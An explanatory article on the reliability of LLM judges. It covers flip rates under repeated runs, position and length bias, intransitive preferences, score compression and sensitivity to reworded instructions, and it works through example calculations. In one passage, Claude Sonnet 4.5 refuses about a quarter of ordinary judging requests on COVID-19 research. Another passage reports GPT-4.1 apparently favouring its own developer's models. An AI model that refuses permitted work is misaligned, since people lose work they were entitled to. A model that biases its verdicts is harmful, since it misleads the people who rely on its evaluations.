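# Inconsistency of LLM judges: contradictory preferences, shifting scores and compressed scales

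## What an LLM judge does and how its verdicts can conflict

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. An LLM judge is an LLM that is given a question, one or two responses to it and an instruction, and returns a verdict, either a score or the name of the better response. Most of the responses come from other language models. The practice spread because paying people to read thousands of answers is slow and expensive, and because early tests went well. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of 58 expert annotators. When GPT-4 and an expert both named a winner, they agreed 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two humans.

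Benchmarks use such verdicts to rank models. Developers also use judges to pick the best of several answers to one request and to select training data. *FairJudge* (2026) names preference-based alignment, in which a model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer, as a use of judges alongside evaluation. Judges can also select the prompts for a benchmark. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo grade prompts from a pool of 200,000 and discarded those that scored too low. They checked these grades against the majority vote of three other language models.

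A judge's task is either pointwise scoring or pairwise comparison. In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one response and gives it a number. The request might read: "Here is the question 'Why do leaves change colour in autumn?' and an assistant's answer. Rate the answer from 1 to 10." In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses, and the request might end: "Reply A if the first answer is better, B if the second is better, C for a tie." Zheng and colleagues published prompts that follow this pattern and request a short explanation before the verdict. Their prompts also list factors to consider, including helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, but don't assign weights to them.

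### From probabilities to a verdict

A language model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. This is called sampling, and it is one reason the same request can produce different verdicts. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most probable tokens. At 0 the software always takes the most probable one, and at 1 it draws in proportion to the model's own probabilities. Even at temperature 0, replies can differ in practice. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used that setting in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* and still sent every request twice to reduce the effect of randomness in the commercial interface.

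When an LLM judge gives a score, the probabilities behind it contain information that the score leaves out. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) gives an example on a scale with a maximum of four stars, with a probability of 0.6 for a score of 4, 0.2 for 3 and 0.2 for 2. The most likely score is 4, but the expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, is 4×0.6 + 3×0.2 + 2×0.2 = 3.4. Two independent draws would agree with probability 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44, so this judge would give different scores in 56% of pairs of identical runs. This percentage is called the flip rate, and for real judges it has to be measured.

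*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) proposed the expected score because judges that answer in whole numbers produced so many ties. GPT-4's token probabilities were not available then, so *G-EVAL* estimated them from 20 samples at temperature 1. Some of the probability goes to tokens that are not scores, so *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) rescales the score probabilities to sum to 1.

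### Position bias and judging in both orders

Pairwise verdicts are prone to position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues measured this by having GPT-3.5 answer each opening question of their benchmark twice, then asking three judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same result after the swap in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. All three tended to favour the answer that came first. These judges date from 2023, and the test was hard, since two answers from the same model are sometimes indistinguishable even to people. But *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports that a later study of twelve judges and more than 100,000 verdicts still found position bias, which was a stable property of each model and strongest when the two candidates were close in quality.

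The common remedy is to judge each pair in both orders. Zheng and colleagues declare a win only if a response wins both times and otherwise record a tie, while Xu and colleagues average the two preferences. Another method, which needs only one judgment per pair, is to assign the order at random and rely on a large sample to balance out the effect of position. Under Zheng and colleagues' rule, a tie can mean either that the judge found the responses equal or that it picked a winner each time according to position. In the test above, 35% of GPT-4's pairs would have been recorded as ties for the second reason.

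### How three benchmarks turn verdicts into a ranking

MT-Bench, by Zheng and colleagues, uses pointwise scoring. GPT-4 gives a mark from 1 to 10 to each of a model's replies to 80 two-turn questions, and the model's result is the mean of the 160 marks. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard instead compare each model's responses with those of a fixed baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes AlpacaEval 2 as using GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. For each of 805 instructions, the judge gives a probability that the evaluated model's response is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. Arena-Hard, by Li and colleagues, has 500 harder prompts and originally used an older GPT-4 as its baseline. The judge sees each pair of responses in both orders and marks its preference on a five-point scale, which gives 1,000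 verdicts per model. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, then converts the verdicts into strengths. Papers that simply count wins instead, such as *SP^2DPO* (2026), treat a tie as half a win.

These designs are still in use. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports results on the second version of Arena-Hard. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same version and takes the results for 28 comparison models from a public store of precomputed figures. An error in those stored verdicts carries over into every later comparison that uses them.

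Researchers often use Kendall's tau to measure how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. Li and colleagues compared each benchmark's ranking of 20 models with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Tau was 0.800 for Arena-Hard, 0.779 for AlpacaEval 2 with its correction for length, and 0.642 for MT-Bench. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so if no models tied, the benchmarks ordered 19, 21 and 34 pairs differently from Chatbot Arena, a difference of two pairs between Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

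Ties can distort tau. When Liu and colleagues replaced expected scores with whole-number scores in a test on summaries, GPT-4's average tau with human ratings rose from 0.418 to 0.446, while Spearman's correlation, another rank measure, fell from 0.514 to 0.502. They attribute the rise to the many ties among whole-number scores, not to better judging.

### Nine verdicts on three responses

Suppose a judge receives three responses to the question about autumn leaves. Response A is short and free of errors but doesn't explain why some leaves turn red. Response B is long and complete but has one small error. Response C is the easiest to read and mentions the red pigments, but it gets an important fact wrong. The judge scores each response twice, on identical requests. It then compares every pair in both orders, and its verdict is the same whichever response comes first.

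| Response | Score, run 1 | Score, run 2 | Pairwise verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | beats B, loses to C |
| B | 8 | 7 | beats C, loses to A |
| C | 7 | 7 | beats A, loses to B |

B's score fell from 8 to 7 even though the request didn't change. This is score drift. Resampling alone caused it here, but a reworded instruction or a new version of the judge can also cause it.

A and B tie at 8 in the first run. All six scores are 7s and 8s, and this clustering of different responses on a few points of the scale is called score compression. The tie may well hide a difference between A and B. If the judge gave A an 8 with probability 0.9 and a 7 with probability 0.1, and gave B an 8 with probability 0.55 and a 7 with probability 0.45, the expected scores would be 7.9 for A and 7.55 for B. A's score would then differ between two runs 18% of the time, and B's about half the time.

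The scores also conflict with the comparisons. Wang and colleagues count a pair as conflicting if the response with the higher score doesn't win the comparison, or if the scores are equal but the comparison has a winner. By that rule, two of the three pairs conflict in each run. C beats A in both runs despite its lower score. The other conflicting pair, A and B in the first run and B and C in the second, has equal scores but a winner in the comparison.

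Finally, the comparisons contradict one another. The judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Preferences that form a cycle like this are called intransitive. No three scores can reproduce them, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Xu and colleagues point out that when a benchmark compares responses with a fixed baseline, such a cycle makes the ranking depend on which response is the baseline, a choice unrelated to the responses' quality. With B as the baseline, A ranks first and C last. With A as the baseline, C ranks first, and with C as the baseline, B does.

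A tie contradiction is similar to a cycle but milder. The judge calls A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C. This isn't necessarily a mistake if "tie" means "too close to tell", because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

### When a conflict proves an error

Consistency and accuracy are separate properties. A judge that always prefers the longer response gives the same verdict on every run and in either order, and it never produces a cycle because responses can be ranked by length. But it is wrong whenever the shorter response is better. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of stability under rewording gives a perfect score to a judge that is wrong on every item, if it is wrong in the same way under both wordings. Zheng and colleagues found that adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency under order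 swapping from 65.0% to 77.5%. They left the examples out of their default prompt because the longer prompt cost four times as much and they could not rule out that the examples introduced new biases.

So consistent verdicts can still be wrong. But if the three responses have a true order from best to worst, at least one verdict in the cycle must be wrong, although the cycle does not show which. If the true order is A, B, C, the only mistake is the verdict for C over A; if it is C, B, A, that verdict is the only correct one. Similarly, at most one of B's two scores can be right. Consistency tests are attractive because they expose errors without anyone having to know the correct answer.

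Accuracy figures can hide the same errors by leaving out some verdicts. The 85% agreement between GPT-4 and human experts covers only the 859 of 1,343 votes in which both sides named a winner, which excludes the verdicts in which GPT-4 contradicted itself. When Zheng and colleagues included ties, and counted verdicts that changed with the order of the answers as ties, agreement on first-turn questions fell to 66%. Two humans agreed 63% of the time, so the judge still looks about as good as a person.

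The proviso about a single order can fail when criteria rank the answers differently. In the example, the order is A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on completeness; and C, A, B on clarity. A beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. A judge that settles each pair by the majority of criteria will produce the cycle even if it reads every answer correctly. Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox. Real judging prompts can allow this, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they combine accuracy, relevance and creativity into one metric.

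This defence has limits. A judge that gave each criterion a fixed weight would produce one total per response, and totals cannot form a cycle. The defence also does not apply to B's changed score, since the judge saw the same text under the same instruction. Anyone building a ranking needs a single order, so even if a cycle is defensible, they must decide which criterion matters most.

### Errors that averaging removes, and errors that it leaves

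Random variation differs from run to run and has no fixed direction, so averaging reduces it. If the runs are independent, averaging n of them divides the standard deviation by √n. With the probabilities assumed above, B's score has a standard deviation of about 0.5. Averaging 25 runs reduces this to about 0.1, small enough to reveal the gap of 0.35 between B and A. Benchmarks also average over hundreds of prompts, which reduces the variation further. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports scores of 52.81, 54.16 and 53.52 from three runs of one Arena-Hard setup.

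Systematic error shifts results in the same direction every time, so repetition doesn't remove it. When the same study had the judge return only a label, with no written reasoning, two runs gave 49.35 and 49.45, and the share of tied prompts rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. Each setup gives fairly repeatable scores, but the two differ by about four points. More runs would make each estimate more precise without closing that gap.

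Position bias is also systematic, so repeating the comparison in the same order doesn't remove it. Swapping the order helps because the bias then favours the other response, and the two errors roughly cancel. Swapping doesn't correct a preference for long answers, since the longer answer stays longer in either order. Dubois and colleagues tested the effect of length by comparing GPT-4 Turbo, the AlpacaEval baseline, with itself under different instructions. Its win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, as a very short answer can leave out something useful. To correct for length, they used a regression that estimates its effect on the verdicts and then predicts what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long. This narrowed the range to between 41.9%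 and 51.6%. This kind of correction works only for a bias that someone has identified and can measure.

Judges may also favour models from their own developer. According to *RLBFF* (2025), the top seven models on Arena-Hard's second version were all OpenAI's when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the judge. GPT-4.1 placed Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro only slightly above GPT-4.1-mini, while human voters on Chatbot Arena ranked the two 1st and 34th. The comparison is only suggestive, because the benchmark consists mainly of coding and mathematics, while the human voters ask about everything. Still, a gap of 33 places is hard to explain by subject matter alone, and calling GPT-4.1 repeatedly would not have closed it.

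## Repeating the same judgment

Random variation is the easiest of these errors to measure, because the test only requires more calls to the same judge, without human ratings or a second judge.

### Running the test and computing the flip rate

To test whether a judge repeats its verdicts, researchers can generate the responses once and store them, since new responses each time would add variation of their own. They then send every request to the judge R times, keeping the prompt, the order of the responses, the judge version and the temperature fixed, and save each verdict.

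Some replies won't contain a readable verdict. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) lost about 24% of one judge's verdicts because the replies hit the length limit before giving one. Requiring the judges to use a fixed format raised the share of valid verdicts to at least 99.8% in the main experiment.

Caching can also make the judge look steadier than it is, because a provider may store a reply and return it when the same request arrives again. Ayyagari recommends switching caching off where the provider allows it. Adding a meaningless string to each prompt also works, but then the test partly measures sensitivity to wording.

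An item's flip rate is the share of run pairs whose verdicts differ. Ten runs make 10×9/2 = 45 pairs. If the judge chose A seven times and B three times, each of the seven verdicts for A differs from each of the three for B, which gives 21 differing pairs, or 47%. A 9–1 split gives 20% and a 5–5 split 56%. A tie counts as a third verdict, so six verdicts for A, three for B and one tie make 18 + 6 + 3 = 27 differing pairs, or 60%. A change from a win to a tie counts as much as a full reversal, so the flip rate measures how often the verdict changes but not how far it moves.

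Ten runs give only a rough estimate for a single item. A judge that picks A with probability 0.7 has a true flip rate of 2×0.7×0.3 = 42%, but a 7–3 split in ten runs gives an estimate of 47%. Definitions also vary. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines "flip rate" as the share of runs that depart from the most common verdict, which would be 30% in this example. Flip rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

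### How often a judge wavers, and how evenly

A benchmark's mean flip rate combines items on which the verdict never changes with items on which it changes often. Suppose a judge gives at least two different verdicts on 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 items, and the flip rates of those 100 items average 40%. The other 900 items have a flip rate of zero, so the mean over the whole benchmark is 10% × 40% = 4%.

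In general, the mean flip rate equals the share of items on which the judge ever changes its verdict times the average flip rate among those items. If there are W such items out of N and their flip rates sum to S, then S/N = (W/N)×(S/W). A mean of 4% could also come from a judge that changes its verdict on 20% of items, with a flip rate of 20% on each. That judge would be much less worrying, since ten runs would split nine to one on each of those items and a majority vote would settle them.

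Both factors depend on the number of runs, R. The share of wavering items can only grow with R, because each additional run is another chance for a different verdict, so only figures with the same R are comparable. The mean flip rate doesn't change systematically with R.

### Four judges at temperature 0

Ayyagari, who works at Google, tested whether a fixed judge version and temperature 0 make verdicts repeatable, as many benchmark builders assume. The test used four judges on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Ten candidate models from Google, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba answered the questions once, and each judge then judged the stored answers ten times. Each run included 5,000 comparisons with the baseline on Arena-Hard and 8,050 on AlpacaEval 2. MT-Bench uses scores, so a flip there is a change in which of two models scores higher on a question, or a change to or from a tie.

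| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Flip rate among wavering items (Arena-Hard / AlpacaEval 2) | Changes of lead, MT-Bench first turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 39.6% / 39.1% | 5.39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 34.0% / 35.1% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 37.8% / 40.3% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 39.8% / – | 14.71% |

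The judges differ mainly in how often they give mixed verdicts on the same comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ten verdicts were mixed on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. Its flip rate on those was 39.6%, which makes its overall flip rate 4.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave mixed verdicts on only about 19 of the 5,000 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on about 14%, or some 700, calculated by dividing its overall flip rate by its flip rate on the mixed comparisons.

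On items where a judge's verdict varies between runs, the flip rate is close to 40% for every judge. It would be 20% if just one verdict in ten differed from the rest on every such item, and 40.7% if all splits from 9–1 to 1–9 were equally common. Gemini's verdicts come close to that even spread. Of the Arena-Hard comparisons where its verdict varied, only 26% had just one verdict that differed from the rest, and half were split 7–3 or more closely. On these close splits, the verdict from a single run is largely a matter of chance. Most of this randomness cancels out over hundreds of prompts, and Gemini's ranking of the ten models hardly changed between runs.

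A judge's flip rate depends on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flipped less often than Sonnet 4.5 on Arena-Hard but more often on MT-Bench. Haiku's flip rate was about 2.9% in a pilot with 80 Arena-Hard prompts, compared with 0.13% in the main experiment. The pilot compared two models from the same family, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, while the main experiment compared each candidate with an old version of GPT-4. Close pairs are harder to judge, which is a likely reason for the higher rate, though Haiku also returned its verdicts in a different format in the pilot. The 0.13% rate is therefore unlikely to hold for comparisons between similar models.

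The pilot also tested whether the order of the answers affected the flip rate. Haiku's rate was 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other, so the random variation wasn't tied to one order. But the two models differ in strength, so the test may have missed an effect of position on pairs closer in quality.

The experiment tested only four judges, all on Google's cloud platform and none from OpenAI. Ayyagari left caching on, which can hide flips but can't create them. The measured rates are therefore lower bounds, and it is safe to conclude that these judges vary at temperature 0. The fortyfold gap between Haiku and Sonnet 4.5 is less certain, because the platform may have cached more of Haiku's replies. Gemini also ran with the smallest reasoning allowance the platform accepts, and a larger one might make its verdicts more or less stable.

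### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same reply

Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but the probabilities can still change slightly between runs. Computers round after each addition, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of its terms. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which it rounds to 101.

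The order changes because servers process many users' requests together in batches. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the same request can share a batch with different requests on different runs, and that graphics processors divide up their sums according to the batch's size. The calculation may be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users still see different results because their request lands in a different batch each time, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, drawing on work by He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab. Fixing the random number generator's seed doesn't help, because the seed controls only the sampling.

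These differences are tiny and usually have no effect. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that the whole text can diverge from that point. This matters for judges that explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, because two runs can diverge at many points in an explanation of a few hundred tokens and may then pick different winners.

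According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), Yuan and colleagues showed in 2025 that changing the number or type of graphics processors, or the numerical precision, also changes what reasoning models write at temperature 0. Ayyagari adds a possible cause in "mixture of experts" models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Other requests in the batch can affect which parts process a token.

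Researchers have documented these mechanisms for language models in general. They remain hypotheses for the four judges above, because customers of a cloud service see only the replies. People who run a judge on their own machines have more control. Thinking Machines Lab has published routines whose results don't depend on the batch, and model-serving software has begun to include them. Elsewhere, the assumption that temperature 0 gives identical output persists. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists LLM judging among the practices that rely on it.

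### Repeatable verdicts can still be close calls

Identical replies don't show that a judge has a clear preference. Suppose a judge returns only a label, and assigns a probability of 0.51 to A and 0.49 to B. At temperature 0 it will name A nearly every time, so its flip rate will be near zero, but at temperature 1 the flip rate would be about 50%. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, called this "fixed randomness" and warned against treating a reproducible verdict as a reliable one.

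Their own measure was McDonald's omega, a statistic from psychological testing. It treats each repeated verdict as a noisy reading of one underlying judgment and estimates the share of the variance in the summed readings that comes from that judgment. Three small open models each picked the best of five answers to 55 questions, 100 times per question, at five temperatures. Omega was exactly 1 at temperature 0 and between 0.42 and 0.80 at the others. Omega assumes numerical readings, but these verdicts were letters with no natural order. It also tends to rise with more repetitions. The flip rate avoids both problems. Newer models have long since replaced the judges in that experiment, but the warning about fixed randomness still applies.

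Temperature accounts for much of the spread between published figures. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1. Yagubyan ran two small OpenAI judges 50 times at temperature 1 on 29 pairs of strong, closely matched answers. On average, 13.6% of the runs differed from the most common verdict. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, so a minority of questions caused most of the instability. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so the figures include position bias as well as random variation.

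The right temperature for the test depends on its purpose. A test of whether someone else could reproduce a published result should use the benchmark's temperature. Close calls are easier to find at a higher temperature, or from the token probabilities if the provider reveals them.

### How much of the error repetition can remove

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) compared random variation with other sources of disagreement in a preregistered audit, whose hypotheses and decision rules were fixed before data collection. The record of when they were fixed is in the author's own files, so no outside body has confirmed the date. The judges graded student essays rather than model output. Twelve judges from four providers each scored 977 Brazilian essays three times at temperature 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli then divided the variance of all the scores among its sources.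 The standard deviations in the table are the square roots of the published variances.

| Source of variation | Share of variance | Standard deviation, points |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% | 117 |
| Overall severity of the judge | 16.7% | 64 |
| A judge's reaction to a particular essay | 14.3% | 59 |
| Repeating the same request | 7.8% | 43 |
| Essay topic | 3.5% | 29 |
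| A judge's severity on a particular topic | 1.0% | 16 |

Averaging several runs reduces only the 7.8% due to repetition. With three runs, the standard deviation from this source falls from 43 points to 25. Averaging does not change the judge's severity or its reactions to particular essays. With all three sources included, a single score from a randomly chosen judge has a standard deviation of about 98 points around the average that a large panel of such judges would give that essay. Averaging an unlimited number of runs from the same judge would reduce this only to 88.

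Much of the random variation also came from the chosen temperature. When Sunkavalli repeated part of the experiment at temperature 0, between 38% and 100% of the variance from repetition disappeared, depending on the judge. The judges remained about as harsh or lenient as before, with average severity moving by no more than 9 points.

The harshest judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored essays an average of 189 points below the human scores, while Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above them. Yet the audit's measure of self-consistency, which runs from 0 to 1, reached 0.80 after a single run for nine judges and after two runs for the other three. That measure compares the variance between essays with the variance between runs, so a judge could deduct 189 points from every essay without lowering its self-consistency.

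Sunkavalli also used four sets of English essays that two trained people had each scored. The best judge's typical error was smaller than the typical difference between the two people on only one set, and the preregistered claim about accuracy failed. Sunkavalli concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate".

A different panel of judges or mix of essays would change the exact shares. The human scores for the Brazilian essays come from practice websites that don't document their raters. The judges were also limited to 100 tokens, too few to reason at length before scoring, and longer replies might vary more. These limitations don't change the finding about replication.

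*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows the same gap between repeatability and accuracy in a smaller study of answers from a language model. Two locally run judges each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Llama was more consistent but less accurate, overrating the answers by 23 points on average, compared with about 10 for Qwen.

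The test is narrow, because all the answers came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, a tiny and outdated model, and both judges are small. The human ratings also agreed unusually well for free text, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of raters. Stronger judges may well come closer to human scores, but the study shows that a repeat rate of 97% is not evidence of accuracy.

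### Voting over several runs

Repeated pairwise verdicts can be combined by majority vote, just as repeated scores can be averaged. Suppose a judge picks the better of two responses with probability 0.7 on each run, the runs are independent and there are no ties. The majority of five runs is right if at least three are right. The probability of this is 10×0.7³×0.3² + 5×0.7⁴×0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168, or 84%.

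| Chance that one run is right | Majority of 5 runs | Majority of 11 runs | Majority of 25 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 55% | 59% | 63% | 69% |
| 40% | 32% | 25% | 15% |

If the judge is right less than half the time on a pair, voting makes the final verdict even less likely to be right. Accuracy can fall this low when the better response is short and the judge favours long ones. The flip rate can't be used to detect the problem, because it is 42% both for a judge that is right 70% of the time and for one that is right 30% of the time. Distinguishing them requires an outside check, such as a sample of human verdicts.

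The first row of the table is also easy to misapply, because a judge with 70% accuracy across a whole benchmark may not have a 70% chance of being right on each item. If it is always right on 70% of the items and always wrong on the rest, voting changes nothing. Real judges at temperature 0 seem closer to this case. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, so voting over those runs can't change those verdicts. If the remaining 12.5% were spread evenly over the possible splits, a single run would differ from the majority on about 3.5% of all comparisons.

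Voting helps more at higher temperatures, where verdicts vary more. Yagubyan found that the majority verdict from 11 runs matched the majority verdict from all 50 runs 95% of the time on average, and that the most unstable questions needed 15 runs. This measures agreement with the judge's own long-run verdict, which may be wrong.

Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for any published result. Five runs give a useful estimate of the flip rate across hundreds of items, but little information about any single item. If response A wins all five, the 95% confidence interval for B's chance of winning another run still extends from zero to about 45%. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, repeated its judgments ten times on 200 items per task. The confidence intervals for average scores were narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical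 gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

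## Rewording the judge's instructions

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most repeatable of the four judges in Ayyagari's experiment. It was just as steady when Bellibatlu and colleagues had it rate summaries for coherence from 1 to 5, giving the same score 99.8% of the time on identical prompts. When they reworded the instruction, that figure fell to 79.2%. A judge's scores can therefore depend heavily on the wording of the instruction even when its flip rate is near zero.

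To measure this dependence, researchers word the same instruction in two ways and have the judge apply both versions to the same responses. They keep everything else fixed, including the order of the responses, the judge version and the temperature. JudgeSense, a benchmark Bellibatlu and colleagues built for this purpose, contains pairs such as "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." If the judge answers YES to one and NO to the other, either the wording or random variation caused the difference.

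### Checking that two wordings mean the same

If two instructions differ in meaning, a judge that follows both correctly will look inconsistent. In an earlier version of JudgeSense, one factuality instruction asked whether the text contained errors, so the answer for an accurate text was NO, while for the other factuality instructions it was YES. The benchmark counted a judge that answered both correctly as contradicting itself. The rate of apparent contradictions was almost the same for every judge, which pointed to a fault in the test. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version and rebuilt the benchmark.

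Bellibatlu and colleagues' software now checks that both instructions in a pair allow the same answers, give those answers the same meaning, name the same quality and aren't nearly identical. These checks can't show that "accurate" and "factually correct" set the same standard for a judge. The researchers acknowledge that no independent person or model rated the 40 pairs.

Small differences in the requested format also matter. Two of the instructions for comparing passages don't tell the judge to reply with a single letter. Among the requests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't refuse, 32.7% of its replies were unreadable on one side of that comparison and 12.2% on the other, so much of the apparent disagreement came from format rather than judgment. The judge also refused about a quarter of these requests, which concerned COVID-19 research. Counting refusals and unreadable replies separately avoids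 inflating the effect of wording.

People can also rate whether two prompts require the same task. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had three annotators do this in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, after Claude 3 Opus wrote four variants of each judging prompt. The average rating was 76 out of 100, but some variants still differed in meaning. One variant of the MT-Bench prompt replaces accuracy and creativity with coherence, informativeness and how well the response meets the user's needs, so a judge could reasonably score the same answer differently under the two prompts.

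Changing the rubric or scale is different from rewording the instructions, because it changes the question itself. Changing when the judge reasons is also more than a rewording. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Qwen3.5-397B labelled 299 conversations twice, first with a prompt that requested only a verdict in tags, then with one that required evidence and reasons before the verdict. The two labels matched for 275 conversations (92%). The other 8% can't all be attributed to wording, because the second prompt also changed the procedure, and a judge changes some labels even when the prompt is identical.

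### Separating wording from random variation

Suppose a judge gives the same verdict twice on 94% of items when the prompt is identical and on 85% when someone rewords it. The verdict changes on 15% of items after the rewording, but it would have changed on 6% anyway, so the rewording accounts for about nine of the 15 percentage points.

Bellibatlu and colleagues make this correction for every judge and task. They send each item to the judge four times, twice with each wording. Their Judge Sensitivity Score is the share of items that receive the same verdict under both wordings. They then subtract the share that receive the same verdict on identical prompts. In the example, the result is 0.85 − 0.94 = −0.09.

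This subtraction can hide a noisy judge's sensitivity to wording. Suppose that on one item a judge picks A with probability p under the first wording and q under the second, and otherwise picks B. Two runs of the first wording agree with probability p² + (1−p)², and two runs of the second agree with probability q² + (1−q)². One run of each agrees with probability pq + (1−p)(1−q), which is lower than the average of the other two probabilities by (p−q)². If the second wording moves the judge from always picking A to always picking B, agreement falls by 100 points. If it moves the probability of A from 0.7 to 0.3, agreement falls by only 16 points, although the judge's usual choice reverses in both cases.

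A small loss is therefore reassuring only if the judge nearly always agrees with itself on identical prompts. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 5.4 points on the coherence task, but it repeated its score only 67.0% of the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret a result when that share is below 90%, so they set aside 11 of 98 combinations of judge and task.

### How many verdicts depend on the wording

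JudgeSense has four tasks, each with five instructions, and 880 items in total from datasets with human labels. The 25 judges come from eight developers, not including OpenAI, and 24 of them ran at temperature 0. The table gives the average loss of agreement beyond random variation.

| Task | Items | Possible verdicts | Judges with interpretable results | Loss from rewording, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
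| Coherence of a summary | 250 | 1 to 5 | 19 | 18.1 |
| Factual accuracy of a statement | 250 | yes or no | 24 | 5.7 |
| Better of two responses | 130 | A or B | 20 | 4.5 |
| More relevant of two passages | 250 | A or B | 24 | 3.4 |

Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so seven Alibaba models aren't seven independent pieces of evidence. After allowing for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could show only for coherence and factual accuracy that the average loss exceeds two points, their threshold for a meaningful effect. They chose the threshold after seeing the first judge's results.

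The choice of judge matters as much as the task. On coherence, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.2 points and Llama 3.1 8B lost 33.2. Size didn't predict stability within the Qwen3 family, where the versions with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters lost 3.2, 0.4 and 3.6 points on relevance.

Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which allows more ways to disagree. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the scores into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the average loss fell to 7.4 points. Choosing between two answers can also hide a change, because a judge whose probability of picking A falls from 0.95 to 0.55 will usually still pick A at temperature 0.

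The software that runs the judge also affects how consistent its scores are. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated summaries in batches of fifty inside an agent program, its agreement on identical prompts fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and its agreement across wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. The gap between the two shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4, even though both had fallen. A paraphrase test should therefore use the same software as the benchmark.

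Yagubyan tested whether rewording the judge's instructions changes the majority verdict. Two judges compared answers to ten questions, with 20 runs under each of two wordings. The majority verdict changed in five of the 20 combinations of judge and question (25%). Some of these changes may be due to chance, because when the votes are nearly even, the majority can differ between two sets of runs even if the wording stays the same.

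### When rewording changes the order of models

Subasic and colleagues tested the effect of wording on a wider range of tasks and then checked whether it changed which model ranked first. Five judges evaluated 12 datasets at a temperature close to 0, using the original prompt and four variants for each type of judgment. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if all verdicts agree and 0 if they agree no more often than expected by chance.

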